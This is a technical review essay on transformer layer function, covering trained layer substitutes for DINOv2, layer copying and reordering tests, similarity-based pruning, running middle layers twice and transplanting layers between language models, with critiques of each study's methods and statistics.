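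### What a trained substitute can and can't show

Raptor is good evidence that reuse is sufficient to approximate DINOv2, but much weaker evidence that DINOv2 itself reuses anything. Suppose one layer doubles a number and the next adds 3. A single substitute layer with enough capacity and some way to distinguish the first pass from the second could do both jobs. It would reproduce every intermediate result exactly, even though the original layers perform different operations.

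Raptor's layers do have a way to tell the passes apart. Each receives the current depth as an extra input, and a small network turns this number into three vectors that rescale the layer's work. Leaving out normalisation and some fixed scaling,

$$x'=x+s_{\mathrm{attn}}\odot A(x),\quad x''=x'+s_{\mathrm{mlp}}\odot M(x'),\quad y=s_{\mathrm{out}}\odot x'',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and the three $s$ vectors change with depth. The seven passes are therefore not strictly seven applications of one function, which is what the hypothesis calls for. The depth input is probably not doing most of the work, though. When the team added it partway through building up their training recipe, it raised the accuracy of the three-layer version from 72.7% to 75.2%.

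A control experiment by Jacobs and colleagues counts more heavily against the strong interpretation. In small-scale experiments, Raptor reconstructed the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained network have separate random weights, so they can't have learned a shared operation. Evidently, the architecture alone can make good reconstruction possible. The team concludes that the blocks reflect both the architecture and something learned.

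The evidence that layer reuse is partly learned comes from stochastic depth, a training method that randomly drops layers. As the dropout rate increased, layers became more similar and Raptor reconstructed the network better. This makes sense because a network that has to work with random layers missing can't depend heavily on any single one. Models trained without layer dropping may not reuse layers to the same degree.

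The comparison of partitions gives modest support to the max-cut boundaries. On a vision transformer trained to classify small photographs, the team built Raptors from max-cut blocks and from ten random divisions into consecutive runs. The max-cut version was often more accurate by more than one standard deviation, but about one in six draws from a normal distribution falls that far above the mean. Twelve layers can be cut in two at only 11 places, so the random two-way divisions had to come from the other ten cuts, which include very lopsided ones such as one layer against eleven. Comparison with an even split would have been a stricter test.

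The best evidence comes from the copying test, an experiment on DINOv2 itself that used no trained substitute. The test replaced one, two or three of the model's layers with others from the same model. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same block and collapsed when it came from a different one, as one would expect if the layers within a block did much the same work.

Replacing a layer with one from another block could do more harm simply because the two layers are farther apart, even if there is no boundary between the blocks. With blocks of seven and five layers, two layers from the same block are 2.5 layers apart on average, and two layers from different blocks are 6 apart. A fairer comparison would replace layer 7 with layer 8, which is one step away but across the boundary, and with layer 1, which is six steps away but in the same block. If the boundary matters more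 than distance, the first replacement should do more damage. Jacobs and colleagues don't match their replacements by distance in this way.

The same test would take little compute to run on Pythia-6.9B. Its first boundary falls after layer 3, so one could replace layer 4 with layer 3 and compare the damage with that from replacing layer 6 with layer 5.

### Copying and reordering layers in language models

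No published study appears to have repeated the Raptor experiment on a language model by training a few reused layers to match the original model at every depth. The nearest counterpart is *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), which converts small Llama-type models into looped ones so that they can spend more computation on a problem. It takes an opening section from the original model's early layers and a looping section and a closing section from later layers, drops the rest, and trains the result further. The loop isn't required to reproduce the layers it replaces, so we can't tell from a successful conversion whether those layers were equivalent.

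A copying test on language models, however, gave the opposite result. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered the middle layers of Llama 2 and BERT without retraining. They skipped layers, shuffled them, reversed them, ran them in parallel, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer. Performance declined gradually when they skipped a few layers or changed the order. Replacing the layers with copies did the most harm, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing.

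Middle layers that tolerate reordering but not copying look more like $x+a+b$ than like repetitions of one operation. Each layer can add something different to the same stream, in a format the others can use. Lad and colleagues found that swapping layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting them, which fits this account. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but reordering hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning more than on other tasks, so for some problems the layers depend on what earlier ones have written.

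This result may be compatible with the one on DINOv2, because the vision experiment replaced at most three layers, whereas the language experiment could overwrite most of the middle of the stack. An unsuitable addition does far more damage when repeated twenty times. Replacing one to three layers of a language model, within and across its blocks, would settle whether the two kinds of model differ.

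How a model was trained also affects which of its layers are interchangeable. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that begin training with a few layers and grow by inserting copies of four middle layers at a time. The copies then diverge. The team compared a grown 24-layer model of 1.7 billion parameters with one trained at full depth from the start. Within each model, they swapped neighbouring runs of one, two, four or eight layers.

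Exchanging single layers did little harm to either model, except near the input. With longer runs of layers, the ordinary model deteriorated quickly, while the grown model lost relatively little for runs of up to four. Exchanging runs of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model's performance to chance, but the grown model stayed above chance.

The four layers within a group are not interchangeable. In the grown model, reversing the order of four consecutive layers did far more harm than swapping runs of two or four layers, which keeps the order within each run. The layers also have roles that recur from group to group. Attention contributes least to the residual stream at the first layer of a group and most at the last. Skipping the second layer strongly disturbs the third, which draws directly on almost every layer before it.

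The repeated unit here is a group of four layers that do different jobs, and each layer is closest in function to the layer four away, not to its neighbours. This is roughly the opposite of what people infer from a bright square in a similarity heatmap, which is that neighbouring layers do the same work. A heatmap of the residual stream could easily miss the pattern, because the stream is a running sum of layer outputs and so looks similar at neighbouring layers whatever those layers do.

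Kapl and colleagues also compared weights directly. The MLP weights of different groups resemble one another in the grown models, but in the ordinary model all such similarities are close to zero. These low similarities don't prove that the layers do different things, because renumbering the neurons inside an MLP can make its weights look unrelated to the original ones without changing what it computes.

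In a follow-up, *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) checked the exchange test on a model trained to run the same four layers six times. Exchanging one pair of layers in the middle hurt this model considerably more than it hurt the ordinary model. A model that looped only its middle, with four separate layers at each end, was about as robust as the ordinary model. Tolerance of exchanges is therefore a poor sign of reuse, since the fully looped model reused its layers the most and tolerated exchanges the least.

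### Removing the layers that change least

Pruning relies on a simpler idea, that a layer which barely changes its input can go. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues made the approach well known in 2024 with *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. For a chosen number $n$ of layers to remove, they measured the angle between the stream before and after every run of $n$ layers,

$$d(\ell,n)=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{x_\ell\cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+n}\rVert},$$

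averaged over texts, and deleted the run with the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model by retraining a small fraction of its weights, which, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, takes a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor. The angles were consistently smaller in the deeper layers, so the team also tried simply cutting layers from near the end.

The method worked in practice, but healing, or retraining the model after deleting layers, makes the results hard to interpret. If the model recovers, the deleted layers may have contributed nothing, or the remaining layers may have learned to do their work.

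Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, go a step further and use similarity to label layers. They classify late "reasoning" layers as idle when the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 95%, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. The threshold is quite permissive. An addition at right angles to the stream leaves the cosine above 0.95 as long as its relative length is below

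$$r=\sqrt{1/0.95^2-1}\approx0.33.$$

A layer can therefore write a vector a third as long as everything accumulated so far and still count as idle.

A layer that barely changes the stream can still determine the model's answer. Suppose the stream is (100, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1) if the right answer is yes and (0, −1) if it is no. The cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.99995. If a later layer turns the sign of the second coordinate into a large difference in the output, the answer depends entirely on that small addition. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* proves more generally that, for any set of distinct labelled texts, there is a transformer that classifies them all correctly but gets every one wrong if the layer that changes its input least is removed.

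The proof shows only that such a model could exist, but the paper also reports a real example in OLMo, an open language model. Layer 16 barely changes its input, yet removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and accuracy on a set of science questions falls to chance.

To see how typical this is, the paper removed layers one at a time from three 32-layer models, always keeping the first two and last two. The absolute correlation between how much a layer changes its input and how much accuracy falls without it was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that a straight line explains, which is 21% in Pythia and only 2% in OLMo. So in Pythia, similarity is a weak predictor of a layer's importance.

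The paper reports that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. This counts every case where the layer's rank among 28 was not exactly right, so random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The share of substantial errors by the paper's own criterion, 53.6%, is more informative.

A layer's importance also depends on the task, so a single heatmap can't capture it. In the same study, deleting layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on one set of mathematics instructions but by only 1% on one set of coding instructions. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved the mathematics score by about 25%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found sharp drops on school maths problems when middle or deep layers were removed from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Multi-step calculations may need some of the layers that look expendable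 on ordinary text.

### Pruning by blocks in speech models

Researchers have compared pruning directly with a visible pair of blocks only in speech models. In the four models that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, the first block covers two thirds to three quarters of the layers and the second usually covers the last four or five. The task was to recognise 35 spoken words. The team deleted layers without retraining, starting from the bottom (but keeping the first layer), from the top, or with the layers that change the representation least.

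When the least-changing layers were deleted first, the models could lose 25% to 42% of their layers and keep 95% of their original accuracy. Most of the deleted layers came from the first block. When layers were deleted starting from one end, accuracy collapsed once an entire block was gone, except in WavLM Large, where it collapsed after only half of the first block was gone.

Removing several layers from the first block of a 12-layer model does little harm, but removing a similar number from the top makes performance collapse. This is fair evidence that the two blocks are not substitutes for each other. It doesn't show that the layers within a block do the same work, since several small and different contributions could each be dispensable for such an easy task. The classifier on top was also trained only on the last layer's output format, so removing the second block could cause a collapse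 even if that block did little except convert its input to that format.

The team also trained small substitutes for the whole stack. If the two blocks were two necessary steps, a substitute with two layers, one trained to match the end of each block, should beat a substitute with one. They found no significant difference, and most of the substitutes kept more than 95% of the accuracy. A single new layer also did well when trained directly on the words instead of to imitate the original. With no layer between the audio features and the linear classifier, accuracy was 79%. The size of a successful substitute here is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to recognise 35 words than of how many operations the original performs. Raptor faces a harder test because it has to match every layer, but the same doubt applies to its ImageNet accuracy.

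### Running middle layers twice

Some researchers repeat layers instead of removing them. *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a 2026 post by the blogger dnhkng, describes how running seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, with no retraining, took the model to the top of a public leaderboard. The post then tests every sequence of consecutive layers in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and so 2,080 such sequences. Repeating sequences in the middle of the stack often improved scores on hard arithmetic and on judging emotions in social situations, while repeating layers near either end harmed performance.

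With that many candidates and only 16 questions of each kind, some runs will look good by luck. The best run in the first search, layers 24 to 34, gained 0.12 on arithmetic, where the unmodified model scored 0.88 out of 1. dnhkng retested about 400 configurations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. None of the four with the best balance of gain and extra computation gained more than 0.03 on arithmetic. The gain on the social scenarios held up better, at about 0.10.

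In the post's figures, repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the combined gain from repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33. This suggests a simpler explanation than the post's interpretation, which is that layers 30 to 34 contain a reasoning circuit that has to run as a whole. If the circuit had to run as a whole, repeating one of its layers shouldn't give most of the benefit.

The post also compares four short texts, two in English and two in Chinese, and finds that the middle layers represent texts with the same content more similarly than texts in the same language. It argues that layers can be run twice where the model uses a format shared across languages. The idea is plausible, but four texts are a very small sample. Subtracting the average of four vectors from each of them makes their pairwise cosines average about −1/3 if they are equally long, so some pairs are bound to look opposed.

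Other work finds that repeating layers sometimes helps, but there is little agreement about which layers to repeat. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains in unmodified models from repeating layers and blending the result with the earlier state to keep the residual stream stable. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that the useful layers to repeat are 7 to 9 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12 to 14 in Devstral-24B, so repetition can evidently help outside the middle of the stack. It notes no known pattern linking these positions to the models' depth, width or training data.

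*From Growing to Looping* makes a controlled comparison between depth-grown models and models trained in the usual way. Repeating four middle layers as much as doubled a grown model's accuracy at copying lists of words, but rarely helped the ordinary model. One extra pass gave the biggest improvement, and more than two often lowered accuracy. Ordinary models can still learn to use repetition. Looping layers 8 to 11 during the last part of training raised the ordinary model's score on school maths problems from 10.6% to 12.6%, and a grown model's from 13.3% to 17.4%.

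A layer can run twice without harm only if it works on its own output. This is more likely when neighbouring layers are highly similar, so repeating a layer tests a property related to the similarity in the heatmap. But a layer can work on its own output without doing the same work as its neighbours, and a second pass may help because it strengthens a contribution that was slightly too weak.

### Moving layers between models

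CKA can also help researchers find layers worth transplanting from one model to another. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. The team found the layers whose place in the model's similarity structure had changed most between the base and reasoning versions, then copied all the weights of those layers into the instruction-following version without further training.

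To find the layers, they computed CKA between every pair of recording points inside a model and kept only the strongest tenth of each point's similarities. They then measured how alike these lists were for each pair of points. If $W_{uv}$ is the result for points $u$ and $v$, dividing by the row total,

$$P_{uv}=\frac{W_{uv}}{\sum_{v'}W_{uv'}},$$

gives the probabilities of a random walk that tends to step between points with similar relations to the rest of the model. The first informative eigenvector of $P$ assigns each point a coordinate. After aligning the two models, the team averaged the coordinates within each layer and calculated the shift

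$$|\Delta_\ell|=\big|g_\ell^{\text{reasoning}}-g_\ell^{\text{base}}\big|.$$

In each model they chose one consecutive span with large shifts, covering 15% to 35% of the layers.

The transplants raised accuracy, averaged over the six models, by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 maths problems used to find the spans, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard school competition. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.8 to 5.6, 1.8 to 6.6 and 1.2 to 9.1) but exclude zero. On 413 other problems not used to choose the spans, five of the six models improved, by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

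The position of the transplant mattered. Transplants of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen span lowered accuracy on average. After transplants of the chosen spans, the receiving model still solved 92% of the problems it could solve before, compared with 82% after the non-overlapping transplants.

The team also tried spans of the same width placed where the weights had changed most, or where a layer's CKA similarities had changed most. The spans from the random-walk analysis had higher average accuracy than both in all 18 comparisons. That analysis also starts from CKA, so the similarity matrix evidently contains useful information about function, but the most obvious way to extract it, looking for the largest changes in similarity, wasn't the best.

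The input text also mattered. Spans found with AIME problems were less effective, even on AIME itself. On AIME 2025, the selected span beat the average of three random spans in only one of six models. The team suggests that the method works better on problems within a model's ability. If so, this would be an important limit on using arbitrary text to find functional regions.

A successful transplant also doesn't mean that the skill resides only in the transplanted layers. Copying layers 13 to 18 from a medical model into its instruction-following parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions by 6.4 points. Copying the parent's layers into the medical model did no measurable harm, with a change of 0.9 points in the medical model's favour. Those layers were enough to transfer some medical ability, but the medical model didn't need its own version of them to maintain its score.

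The method selects spans of layers whose relations to the rest of the model changed during training, so these spans are not necessarily blocks of similar layers. In OLMo 3 7B, the team followed layers 8 to 14 through successive stages of reasoning training. Similarity within the span rose at first and then fell below its starting level, but transplanting the layers from the final stages into the base model still improved its maths scores.
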